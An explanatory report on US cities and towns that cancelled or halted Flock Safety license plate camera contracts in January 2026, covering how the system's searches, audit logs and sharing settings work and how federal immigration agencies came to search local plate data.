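# US local governments that dropped Flock Safety license plate cameras in January 2026

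## What do Flock cameras record, and who can search the data?

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a roadside camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, reads their license plates and stores each plate with the time and place. Police in the United States use the records to find stolen cars and trace suspects. The dominant supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that leases the cameras to police departments and other customers and runs the database that holds the records. In January 2026, some US cities and towns cancelled their Flock contracts, switched the cameras off or declined to renew. Audits and news reports had shown that federal immigration agencies, or local officers acting for them, were searching plate data from local cameras. Immigration was not the reason for every decision, and not all of the decisions were council votes.

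Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer, founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, after a string of break-ins in his Atlanta neighborhood. Its first customers were homeowners' associations, and police contracts later came to dominate the business (Gioino, 2026, *Flock Safety has been a venture darling*). In the first half of 2026, its annual recurring revenue, roughly the yearly value of its running subscriptions, passed $500 million. Investors valued the company at more than $8 billion.

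Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). The number of cameras is less certain. Flock reported more than 80,000 in late 2025. Popa's *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (2026) put the total number of plate readers on US roads at over 100,000 in June 2026, the vast majority of them Flock's. *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a campaign site that opposes the cameras, gives 120,000 for September, which is possible but comes from a weaker source.

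Cancellations were few compared with that customer base. Michigan Public counted at least 30 localities that had deactivated cameras or cancelled contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. Growth slowed later in 2026, and on December 2 Flock cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports the cuts alongside a series of controversies that had led some municipalities to cancel. The founders told staff only that some of the year's challenges were industry-wide and some were "specific to Flock."

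### One car passes one camera

According to Flock Safety (2025), its standard plate reader, the Falcon, runs on solar power, turns on when it detects motion and sends its pictures over the mobile phone network. Because it needs no power line or cable, a city can put one on almost any pole. The camera takes a still image of a passing car, usually from behind.

Software in the cloud then reads the plate's characters and issuing state. It also identifies the vehicle's make, body type and color, along with distinguishing features such as damage, a roof rack or a bumper sticker. Flock used to call this description a "Vehicle Fingerprint" and now sells it as "Vehicle Signature" search. The software stores the results as text in a central database, which makes millions of photographs searchable. The record is usable even if the plate is missing or half-hidden.

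The record does not include the driver's name. An officer who wants a name runs the plate through the state's registration records, which are in a separate database. In slides prepared for New Mexico legislators, Flock Safety says its plate readers do not use facial recognition or track speed. The company does sell other cameras that follow people, as well as drones.

The software then compares the plate with lists of wanted vehicles, which police call hot lists. The main one is the FBI's National Crime Information Center list, and departments can add their own. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes Langley as saying in 2020 that the cameras were looking for about a quarter of a million vehicles that were stolen, connected to a warrant or named in an alert for a missing child. The system immediately alerts nearby officers to a match. Flock refreshes the FBI list at least once every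 24 hours, so an entry can be out of date. Under the procedure in a Flock Safety fact sheet, officers confirm the match with their dispatcher.

Flock also keeps records of cars that match no police list, which is nearly all of them. It deletes records after 30 days by default, but customers can change that period. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, cut theirs to 14 days in late 2025. New Hampshire law gives police three minutes to delete a plate that matches no list, a rule that the ACLU's *How to Pump the Brakes* presents as a model. Three minutes is long enough to alert police to a stolen car, but too short to let detectives look up where a car was days earlier, which is much of what they value in the system.

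The 30-day retention period is only a default. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* that the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found at least one Flock agreement that let the company keep data for five years. Departments also decide how long to keep the results of searches their officers have run.

### One officer runs one search

After a gunman killed two people at Brown University on December 13, 2025, Providence police had no name or plate number, but they had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino reports that they searched for the car in a network of more than 70 Flock cameras with 30 days of history. It had passed cameras 14 times since December 1. Police got the plate number from the images and used it to find a rental company, and within a week they had traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

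An officer can search by full or partial plate, or by a description with a place and time range. Officers can also search in ordinary language. Popa gives the example of a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker. The system returns matching sightings from every camera the officer's agency may search. Other tools list the vehicles that visited a chosen set of places, or use what Flock Safety markets as "convoy analysis" to find cars that tend to travel together.

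Officers must enter a reason before running a search. For a long time, a vague word such as "investigation" was enough. In December 2025, Flock began to also require an offense type, chosen from a menu based on the FBI's crime categories, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026). Departments can also require a case number. No judge reviews these entries, and the software cannot check whether the reason is true.

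### What the audit log records

Each search leaves an entry in an audit log. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by Langley, says that the company keeps these entries permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search covered. The entries therefore remain after the plate data is deleted.

Customers get two versions of the search log, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. The Organization Audit lists searches by a department's own officers, and the Network Audit lists searches of the department's cameras by outsiders. Both give the user, the user's agency, the date, the plate or filters, the stated reason, any case number, and how many networks and cameras the search covered. Neither gives the results, so a city can learn from the log that an agency in another state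 searched its cameras for a certain plate, but not whether the search found the car.

On May 9, 2025, a user at a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched a pool of cameras that included those of Prosser, a small city in Washington state. The log available to Prosser gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." The sheriff later said that the woman's family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records showing that the office had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her. Prosser could not tell from the log which account was right.

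The log helps catch misuse only if somebody reads it, and often nobody did. When the Washington researchers requested audits, the city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had no records because it had never run either report. In Florida, police arrested an officer in August 2026 for allegedly making more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car, starting in September 2024. If the charge is right, the system recorded the misuse for almost two years before it led to an arrest.

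Since December 2025, Flock has also masked some fields in the Network Audit, which leaves outsiders with less information to check. Flock says the change protects officers and ongoing investigations from exposure through public records requests.

### Who decides which agencies can search

Each customer has its own network of cameras and data, and an administrator at the agency chooses who else may search it. Under the narrowest setting, local only, nobody outside the department can search. One-to-one sharing opens the network to another named agency. An administrator can also share with every agency within a given radius, such as 10 miles. Statewide lookup opens the network to participating agencies in the same state, and national lookup opens it to those across the country. Private customers, such as shops and homeowners' associations, can share their data with police but cannot search police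 data.

Police departments that join Flock Safety's national lookup can search one another's cameras, though the company says they can search for only one complete plate number at a time. Departments join by ticking a single checkbox. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that three quarters of its police customers had joined by autumn 2025, according to *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025). Federal agencies could use the statewide and national lookups until August 2025, when Flock limited them to one-to-one sharing. In January 2026, Flock added a switch that turns off all federal sharing at once.

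One-to-one sharing can link an agency with a few neighbors or with thousands of partners. Flagstaff's police left both lookups in late 2025 and shared with just two local agencies. *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, van Pelt's analysis of audit logs, found that the police in Pittsboro, Indiana, had 3,968 sharing partners for a system they had used 17 times in the previous 30 days. After Flock disabled National lookup for California agencies in March 2025, the average number of new one-to-one links there rose from under 7 a week to more than 40. Van Pelt infers that the software was accepting requests automatically, and a Flock training video shows such an option. The analysis comes from a site critical of Flock, and van Pelt warns that the logs look unreliable. Still, the Pittsboro figure alone shows that a city that leaves National lookup may go on sharing with most of the country.

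Flock says its customers alone control all these settings. But in February 2026 Michigan Public reported that many city officials had learned only afterwards how widely they were sharing data. Police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had turned on a nationwide setting without telling them, and that statewide lookup had been active on 29 of their 30 cameras since installation, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). Over more than a year, more than 250 California agencies ran about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorized.

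In an email to California police the same month, Flock Safety (2026) replied that customers can always see the settings. It also conceded that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped. Both sides may be right about the settings, since an administrator could have checked and changed the sharing setting without having chosen it in the first place.

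The settings also apply only to searches by other customers. Flock's standard agreement lets the company disclose an agency's data "for investigative purposes," and Stanley points out that this applies even if the department shares with no one. Flock says it never shares data on its own. Boston's police had the clause changed before they signed, which suggests that a city with some bargaining power doesn't have to rely on that assurance.

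### How a city buys the service, and who can end it

Cities lease the cameras and never own them. An annual subscription fee covers permits, installation, maintenance and training, according to Flock Safety's *License Plate Readers*, and it rises with the number of cameras. In Berkeley, California, the police oversight board put annual fees at roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each Flock program. Departments pay from their own budgets or with grants, and Flock has let prospective customers run a pilot before signing anything.

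These arrangements affect who gets a say, because local rules usually base the need for council approval on spending. In many cities a manager can sign a small contract alone, and a grant or a free trial may draw little attention. After Denver's city council voted to end the relationship with Flock, the mayor negotiated a free six-month extension, which did not need the council's approval.

The power to drop the cameras depends on the form of local government. In many US cities, an elected council approves contracts and hires a city manager, who supervises the police chief. In other cities, an elected mayor runs the departments. In much of New England, an elected select board, often of three or five members, governs the town. Whoever approved the contract can normally end it before its term runs out (early termination) or let it lapse (non-renewal). A chief or manager who lacks that power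 can often still order the cameras turned off while the contract remains in force (deactivation).

Mountain View took two of these steps in February 2026. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on February 2, saying he no longer had confidence in the vendor, and the council voted unanimously on February 24 to terminate the contract. A council vote does not always end a contract, since some agreements do not let a city leave early just because it has changed its mind.

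## How did immigration agencies come to search local plate data?

The federal agencies involved are all part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country. Its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), has traditionally worked on crimes such as drug and human trafficking. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) includes the Border Patrol.

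Federal agents asked local officers to run Flock searches for them, and for part of 2025 CBP and HSI also ran their own searches on trial accounts. Local settings determined which cameras both kinds of search covered. If a police department had National lookup or Statewide lookup switched on, sometimes without knowing it, searches by other participating agencies automatically included its cameras.

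### Local officers searched for ICE

The first public evidence came from Danville, Illinois. Anonymous researchers obtained the log of searches of the city's cameras and shared it with the technology news site 404 Media. In *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published in May 2025, the site reported more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. The searches dated from June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*.

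Officers across the country typed reasons for their searches such as "immigration," "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO," which refers to ICE's deportation branch. Some searches mentioning ICE took place under President Biden, but all those that gave "immigration" as the reason came after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), a Florida state trooper describes how ICE gets plate data without logging in to Flock. An ICE agent phones about a driver, and the trooper asks to see a warrant for the person's arrest or deportation. The trooper then searches the area where ICE expects the car to be and works out from the results where the driver goes and when. ICE uses this to plan the arrest.

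Florida police can legally search license plate data for immigration enforcement. In some other places, sanctuary laws, which are state or local laws that limit help to federal immigration enforcement, forbid local police to do this. But Washington state's sanctuary law does not bind Florida police, even when their search covers cameras in Washington.

Local police sometimes ran Flock searches for immigration agents who asked informally. According to a local blog cited by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, agents from HSI and other agencies emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 to ask for searches, and officers from several departments in western Washington ran them. In Virginia, the Warren County Sheriff's Office ran more immigration searches than any other agency in the state and confirmed that federal immigration agents had asked for them. The ACLU, summarizing Virginia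 reporters' work, says that 3,000 of the more than 7 million searches of Virginia cameras in a year were related to immigration.

Other officers work for ICE under formal agreements through a federal program called 287(g), which gives state and local police certain immigration enforcement powers. In August 2025, Florida enrolled nearly 800 officers of its Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that the January 2026 log of Ball State University in Indiana contained 38 searches for which these officers gave immigration as the reason, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Nine other agencies, including state police in Texas, Tennessee and Nebraska, also ran immigration-related searches that month. Jay Stanley of the ACLU said the growth of 287(g) had made the question of direct federal access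 "almost moot."

Federal agents have also borrowed local officers' accounts. Police in Loveland, Colorado, admitted giving the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives access to their Flock account for ICE-related searches, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. In Palos Heights, Illinois, a Drug Enforcement Administration officer used a local detective's account. Senator Wyden of Oregon cited that case in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission and blamed weak login security. Flock did not require a second login step, which would have made the detective approve each login from a new computer. Borrowed passwords are hard to detect afterwards because the log records the account but not who used it.

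Police may be able to help ICE without running a search, because the cameras compare every passing plate with hot lists. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, June 2026) raised the possibility that such lists flag immigrants' cars, but it was published too late to affect the January decisions.

### CBP and HSI had accounts of their own

Flock offered federal agencies the same trial period, or pilot, that it gave prospective local customers. According to Flock's timeline, Homeland Security Investigations had a pilot from March 3 to May 1, 2025, and Customs and Border Protection had one from May 9 to August 24. The FBI, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and two ATF offices also had pilots, some of which began during the Biden administration.

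The Border Patrol could use its own account to ask a police department for one-to-one sharing, which the department could accept or refuse. Wyden (2025) wrote in an October letter to Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, that CBP could also use National lookup. National lookup gave CBP far more data with far less effort, because no local administrator had to approve CBP separately.

The pilots became public in August 2025, when the Denver television station 9NEWS found that Loveland's police were sharing data with the Border Patrol. Flock at first called this a private arrangement and said the Border Patrol was neither a customer nor on the nationwide network, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*. Within about a week, new reporting contradicted that account. 9NEWS reported that the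 access came through a pilot program, and logs from three police departments showed that CBP had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments said it had not known it was sharing data with CBP.

Langley admitted to the CBP and HSI pilots on August 25. In his statement *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), he wrote that the pilots were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, that Flock had "communicated poorly," and that it had paused all federal pilots the week before. Flock had also failed to create separate permissions for federal users, so local police had no easy way to treat the Border Patrol differently from a neighboring town's police.

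Before this, Langley had denied that Flock had federal contracts. That may have been literally true of DHS, since a pilot comes before a contract. But Flock had also told its police customers that it had no relationship with DHS, which was false while the pilots were running. Flock conceded this to Wyden's office and blamed an "internal miscommunication." Flock also regularly says that ICE has no direct access, but HSI, which is part of ICE, had an account for two months in spring 2025.

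Reports differ on how heavily CBP used its account. Flock told Wyden's office that CBP ran about 200 searches during the pilot and HSI about 175. UWCHR found thousands of Border Patrol searches in Washington logs, from at least May 9 to August 24, the same dates as the pilot. Part of the gap may arise because a nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every department it covers. Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of 17 Washington agencies, so 200 searches could have left as many as 3,400 entries. UWCHR does not say how many distinct searches its figure represents, so Flock's number could be right or much too low.

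### Illinois and Colorado found immigration searches in their logs

A 2023 Illinois law bans sharing plate reader data for immigration enforcement. Before getting access, out-of-state police must declare in writing that they will not use the data for that purpose. In June 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that outside agencies had made 262 immigration-related searches of plate data from Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. Capitol News Illinois reported that the searches ran from mid-January to the end of April. Giannoulias also said 46 out-of-state agencies had searched Illinois records in violation of the law.

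The searches came through National lookup. The Mount Prospect Police Department called them a clear violation of state law in its *Police Department Response to Flock License Plate Reader Investigation* (2025) and said it had learned of the problem from the state's investigation.

Giannoulias then ordered a sample audit of data sharing by 12 local agencies, according to WAND, a television station in Springfield. The audit found that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois cameras. Giannoulias announced this on August 25, the day of Langley's admission, and accused Flock of breaking state law. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that Flock disputed that conclusion and that the law sets no specific penalty. *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, 2025)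 points out that Giannoulias did not say CBP had been looking for immigration-related information. The Mount Prospect finding is stronger evidence of immigration searches, because the reasons logged for those searches were related to immigration.

Denver's logs recorded nearly 1,400 searches of its data by police nationwide in 2024 and 2025 for reasons related to ICE or immigration, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Denver's police left the national network on April 8, 2025, after opposition from the city council, but kept sharing data with other Colorado departments, including Loveland's, whose account ATF had used to run searches for ICE. Denver later stopped sharing with Loveland.

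### The Washington study counted agencies by route

UWCHR made the most systematic count. Starting in July 2025, it requested records from 48 Washington law enforcement agencies known to use Flock, and it had reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions when it published its study in October. It asked each agency for the log of its own searches, the log of outside searches of its data, and its list of sharing partners. By comparing the last two, it could separate agencies that had formally shared with the Border Patrol from agencies whose cameras the Border Patrol had searched without formal sharing.

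| What the records contained | Washington agencies |
|---|---|
| One-to-one sharing with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025 | at least 8 |
| Border Patrol searches without any such sharing | at least 10 |
| The agency's own search with "ICE" as the reason | 1 |
| Outside police searching the agency's cameras for immigration-related reasons | 19 |

The categories overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. The numbers are also minimums, because five cities refused to release their logs of outside searches. One of them, Arlington, had a one-to-one data-sharing arrangement with the Border Patrol.

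The only local searches on behalf of ICE came from the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, where a user ran two searches across 89 networks on May 23, 2025, with "ICE" as the reason. UWCHR concluded that these almost certainly broke the Keep Washington Working law, which bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. Three other departments had searched on behalf of HSI or a person with the same name as an HSI agent. Those cases are harder to judge because HSI investigates ordinary crimes, but by 2025 the government had reportedly diverted some 90% of its staff to help with deportations.

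UWCHR considered two explanations for how the Border Patrol had gained access to data from the ten departments in the second row. Flock might have given the Border Patrol access to the whole system, or the departments might have joined National lookup, which opened their data to everyone who used it. The released records did not show which departments had joined. Wyden's letter, published five days earlier, makes the second explanation more likely, because it describes CBP as using National lookup during the pilot. So does the finding that three agencies with no recorded searches of either kind appeared to limit access to police within the state. Even so, a department had not knowingly agreed to share data with the Border Patrol if it had joined National lookup to work with other police forces and Flock had told it that DHS was not on the system.

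The settings records were confusing. Renton's police had a list of 91 organizations that shared data with them, yet their searches covered as many as 6,511 networks. In Yakima, two lists of sharing partners were both dated May 19, 2025. The Border Patrol and HSI appeared only on the more detailed one, so a police chief who checked only the shorter one would have had no reason to suspect that the department was sharing data with them.

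### Mountain View: 600,000 searches and no stated reasons

Mountain View, California, had tried to keep immigration agencies from searching its plate data. State law bars sharing the data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and the city's policy was stricter. California police agencies needed approval from the city's police chief, or someone the chief had named, to access the data, and they had to accept city rules that banned its use for immigration enforcement. About 75 agencies had that approval.

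Mountain View's first camera went live on August 14, 2024, and National lookup was active on it for about three months. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists the federal agencies that searched its data: ATF offices in Kentucky and Tennessee, Air Force bases in Virginia and Ohio, the General Services Administration's inspector general, and Lake Mead National Recreation Area. ICE and CBP were not among them. By Flock's timeline, ATF offices in Louisville and Nashville had pilots at the time, so the pilot program had probably exposed the city's data well before CBP joined it.

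Statewide lookup lasted much longer, until police found the setting and turned it off on January 5, 2026. The Mountain View Voice had requested the search records in July 2025, which partly prompted the deeper police review. The newspaper's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) counted roughly 600,000 searches by the more than 250 unapproved agencies from December 2024 through December 2025.

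That is about 1,500 searches a day in a city with no more than 30 cameras. Most of the searches probably had nothing to do with Mountain View. When a detective in San Diego searches statewide for a stolen truck, the query covers every participating city, and each city logs it. The total therefore measures how often those 250 agencies used the tool.

No one had publicly shown that any of the 600,000 searches concerned immigration before the council voted in February to end the contract. But nobody outside the police could check, because the department had blacked out the reason field in the records it released, saying it might contain personal information. The police chief, Mike Canfield, said nothing had "jumped off the page" in a first review. The newspaper asked for a search of the records for nine terms, including "ICE" and "CBP," but the results were not ready when it published. In Santa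 Cruz, officials who could read the reasons found what looked like immigration searches by other California police.

Sharing data with approved agencies also carried a risk. Police in El Cajon had Mountain View's permission to search its data and ran about 7,000 searches over the same period. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View ended El Cajon's access on January 30, after the newspaper asked about it.

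Mountain View blamed Flock for turning on the lookups. A Flock spokeswoman replied that the settings "are always under the control of the agency," according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The dispute may be impossible to settle. The police report to the council stated that a single click could turn either lookup on or off and that Flock had no log from that period of who had done so, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). Flock also could not tell whether the federal searches in 2024 had returned any data.

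The police also missed the problem in their regular audits, which Canfield said had mostly looked at their own officers' searches. Their spot checks of outside access found nothing wrong, and the report to the council did not explain why. They found the problem only when they ran the full log of outside searches, which Flock makes available to every customer. Canfield told the council that the department had not set up the lookups or known about them, according to San José Spotlight (2026).

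### What a log entry can prove

A log entry is good evidence of which account searched which network and when, but much weaker evidence of why, because the searcher types in the reason.

An entry marked "ICE" is fairly convincing evidence of a link to immigration enforcement, since an officer has little motive to invent one, but it leaves some doubt about the search's purpose. Florida's wildlife officers labeled some of their January 2026 searches "Immigration (criminal)" and others "Immigration (civil/administrative)," which many sanctuary laws treat differently. Border Patrol users in Washington entered "narcotics trafficking" and "money laundering" for some searches and "immigration" for others.

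A stated reason that doesn't mention immigration is weak evidence that a search was unrelated to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation gave Wyden's office a dataset of 11.4 million nationwide Flock searches over six months. In more than 14% of them, at least 1.5 million searches, the only reason given was the word "investigation," with no case number. Any of those searches could have been run for a burglary inquiry or as a favor to ICE. Until August 18, 2025, some users did not have to give a reason, because Flock let agencies require a case number instead. Flock removed that option shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it.

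After the news site CalMatters reported in July 2025 that 10 California agencies had run illegal searches, immigration terms became rare in the state's search logs. Santa Cruz Local's *Dozens of California agencies shared license plate data with feds* (2025) notes that many of the same agencies went on to run hundreds of searches with no case number and no reason beyond "investigation." Officers may have stopped searching for ICE, they may have stopped writing it down, or Flock's software may have kept the evidence out of the logs. Flock began to block California searches that contained immigration keywords in July 2025, and in January 2026 it said that blocked searches are not "stored, or logged on the cameras where they are blocked." If so, a city's log would omit the blocked attempt and show only a second attempt under another word, which would look like any other search.

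A search can also cover a city's network without finding a matching record there. In an April 2026 memo, the Palo Alto Police Department (2026) acknowledged that outside agencies' nationwide searches had covered its network, but reported that it had no records matching them. It also found no searches by ICE, CBP or DHS. Even when a search finds a car and an arrest follows, the log cannot establish that Flock led agents to the driver. The Border Patrol also monitors drivers through other plate reader systems, according to The Independent.

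The known immigration searches are a minimum, and the true number is unknown. Wyden called them "likely just the tip of the iceberg." Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, replied that credible allegations of abuse across 6,000 communities were so few as to be statistically negligible, according to Hansen-White (2025). But so many searches are logged with generic reasons that most abuse can't be identified from the logs, so we would expect few known cases even if abuse were common.

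### What Flock changed, and what a searcher can still do

Flock's main reply is that customers own their data and decide who can search it. The company also says that ICE has no direct access, that the pilots are over, and that local communities decide whether to cooperate with ICE in states where doing so is legal. Flock also rebuilt parts of its software.

| Date | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
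| March 2025 | National lookup turned off | California agencies |
| June to August 2025 | Automatic blocks on searches containing immigration keywords | Illinois and Colorado, then California, then New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington |
| August 2025 | Federal label on federal accounts, and no more access to the lookups | Nationwide |
| November 2025 | Keyword blocks available on request | Any agency |
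| December 2025 | Mandatory choice of offense type | Every search |
| January 2026 | One switch to turn off all federal sharing | Any agency |

The August change was an improvement because it stopped CBP from using National lookup to search the cameras of departments that had never approved its access. A city council that voted in January 2026 believing the Border Patrol could still search its cameras this way was relying on outdated information. But Flock made its own case harder to believe. In late January 2026, it denied any work with DHS agencies on its page about ICE and did not mention the pilots there. It later added a full list with dates.

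None of these changes stops a local officer from searching plate data on ICE's behalf. The January switch blocks federal accounts, which a local officer does not need. The keyword filter catches searches labeled "immigration" but not those labeled "investigation." In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Santa Cruz council member Susie O'Hara worried that police could pick a more "palatable" option from the offense menu. The menu can still help when officers are honest. The wildlife officers in Florida labeled their searches as immigration, so any city that read its January log could have seen them and stopped sharing with that agency.

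*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes further changes that Flock announced in August 2026. Police will have to enter a code that ties each search to a case, and cities can choose which offense types outsiders may search for, so they can exclude immigration. Software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until their department completes a review, and the standard retention period falls from 30 days to seven. Flock gave customers until January 1, 2027 to adopt many of the new safeguards.

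The case code should make idle or personal searches riskier for officers. It would do less to prevent searches for ICE, since the Florida trooper who described helping immigration agents said officers already pull a case number for each search. The offense filter depends on the searcher choosing the right offense. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, called the package "window dressing" because police still decide when to search. He thinks judges should make that decision.

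Wilkins (2026) reported in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that in November 2026, ICE was still getting Flock searches through state and local police. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said that officers had entered "hehehe" and "LOL" as reasons for searches. A Flock spokesperson said Flock was the only major plate reader company without a DHS contract.

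## Which local governments dropped the cameras in January 2026?

The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database of local governments that have cancelled or not renewed plate reader contracts since the start of 2025. The database lists seven for January 2026. The institute is suing over plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California. Most of the other details below come from local news reports and town records. A dash marks a missing detail.

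| Place | Date | Who decided | Vote | Form of decision | Cameras | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, California | January 13 | City council | 6-1 | Early termination | 8 | Distrust of Flock, data sharing, immigration enforcement |
| Los Altos Hills, California | Probably January 15 | City council | — | Early termination | 40 in late 2024 | Privacy and data security |
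| Sunset Valley, Texas | January 20 | City council | 4-1 | Non-renewal | More than 2 | Residents' distrust of Flock |
| Watertown, Massachusetts | January 27 | City manager | No vote | Cancellation before installation | 8 ordered, none installed | Distrust of Flock's handling of data |
| Natick, Massachusetts | Last week of January | Select board | Unanimous | End of a police trial | — | The board had not known about the trial |
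| Bend, Oregon | January | City council | — | Pilot ended five months early | — | — |
| Greenfield, Massachusetts | January | — | — | Early termination | — | Lack of funds |

The city councils of Santa Cruz, Los Altos Hills, Sunset Valley and Bend voted to drop the cameras, as did Natick's select board. Watertown's city manager dropped them without a council vote. The database does not list who decided in Greenfield.

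Santa Cruz dropped its Flock cameras partly because of immigration enforcement. Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026) reports that council members repeatedly voiced distrust of the company and worries about immigration under the current federal administration. Lookout Santa Cruz reports that council member Sonja Brunner voted against ending the contract, which required 30 days' notice. The city had eight cameras, according to Gioino's *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (2026).

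The link to immigration is less direct elsewhere. Watertown residents worried that immigration agencies would get the data, and the city manager mentioned concern about sharing it with federal agencies. In Sunset Valley, immigration was a minor theme in residents' comments to the council. The reasons given for Los Altos Hills, Natick and Greenfield don't include immigration, and the database lists no reason for Bend. Concerns described as "privacy" can include fear of ICE, so immigration may have mattered in more places than these short descriptions suggest.

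Some of the seven had neighbors that had recently dropped Flock. Cambridge, next to Watertown, ended its contract in December 2025. Austin, which surrounds Sunset Valley, let its contract expire in June 2025, and nearby Hays County and San Marcos dropped theirs later that year. Two Sunset Valley residents cited Austin and Hays County when they wrote to their council. In Oregon, Eugene, Springfield, Lane County and Lincoln City all withdrew in December, a month before Bend. That timing suggests they influenced Bend but doesn't establish it.

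### Watertown cancelled before any cameras went up

Watertown, a city just west of Boston, pulled out of a contract for eight cameras before Flock had installed any of them, according to Watertown News' *Watertown Cancelling Contract for Flock License Plate Reading Cameras*. The city manager, George Proakis, had signed the contract in September 2025.

In late November, Proakis told the city council that officers would search the system only as part of an ongoing investigation and tie each request to a documented case, and that the department would audit the searches every month. He said police elsewhere in Massachusetts could formally request data, but federal agencies and out-of-state police would not receive any.

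Section 5.3 of the contract allowed Flock to disclose data to government agencies if it had a "good faith belief" that doing so would help with problems such as security or fraud. The ACLU of Massachusetts had contacted the city about data sharing and raised a concern about the contract. Watertown News reported in December that Flock had said the clause was for emergencies. Proakis called the wording "complicated and far from ideal," and the city asked Flock to disclose data only when a court had issued a warrant. The council president, Mark Sideris, wanted a council committee to discuss the police department's draft policy in public before anyone approved it.

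On January 21, 2026, Watertown police held a public "Tech Talk" about the cameras and their other technology. Most of the residents who came raised concerns about Flock, including that federal immigration agencies could use the data. Police Chief Justin Hanrahan replied that Flock cameras in other communities had already helped solve crimes in Watertown, including forced entries into homes and the theft of donations from a church.

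Proakis announced six days later that he would cancel. He told the council that he had "a lot of faith" in the police but could not vouch for an outside company. He said that tracking a license plate would be valuable in a random kidnapping where police knew only the plate of a stolen car, but that such kidnappings are very rare. He did not think the small chance of one justified giving the data to a company that residents distrusted.

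He objected more to Flock than to plate readers. He said the city had meant its contract to rule out sharing data with federal agencies and that there was some room to tighten the wording, but he preferred "a cut and a fresh start." So the decision did not depend on Flock refusing to change the clause. It also could not have been based on misuse of Watertown's data, because the city had not collected any.

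Proakis did not rule out buying plate readers later, from a vendor that suited the city and under a policy the council had helped design. The police chief was due to meet the ACLU's attorney that week to go over the draft policy. The announcement did not end the contract, and Proakis still had to work out with the city's procurement office how to leave it.

Watertown drivers could still end up in Flock's database. Neighboring Waltham had put up 15 cameras by November 2025, including one near the Watertown line, and Proakis said private businesses in Watertown might have their own. If other police departments kept helping as Hanrahan described, Watertown would also keep some of the benefit of cameras its neighbors paid for.

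### Natick's board had not known about the trial

In Natick, a town west of Boston, the select board voted unanimously to end a trial of Flock cameras that the police had started without its knowledge. The board felt "blindsided," according to Brown (2026) in *Nearby in Natick*, and the police chief, James Hicks, apologized. Brown's report, dated Sunday, February 1, places the vote in the previous week.

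The board also had the town set up a working group to study plate readers, so the vote did not permanently rule them out. Police in neighboring Wellesley had used plate readers since 2014 and had one fixed Flock camera and Motorola readers mounted on vehicles. Their chief said the readers had helped in burglary and mail theft cases.

The Institute for Justice instead describes the vote as a decision not to renew when the pilot expired, but it also labels the case an early termination. Brown's account is more specific and fits that label better. In both accounts, the police lost the cameras because elected officials learned about them late.

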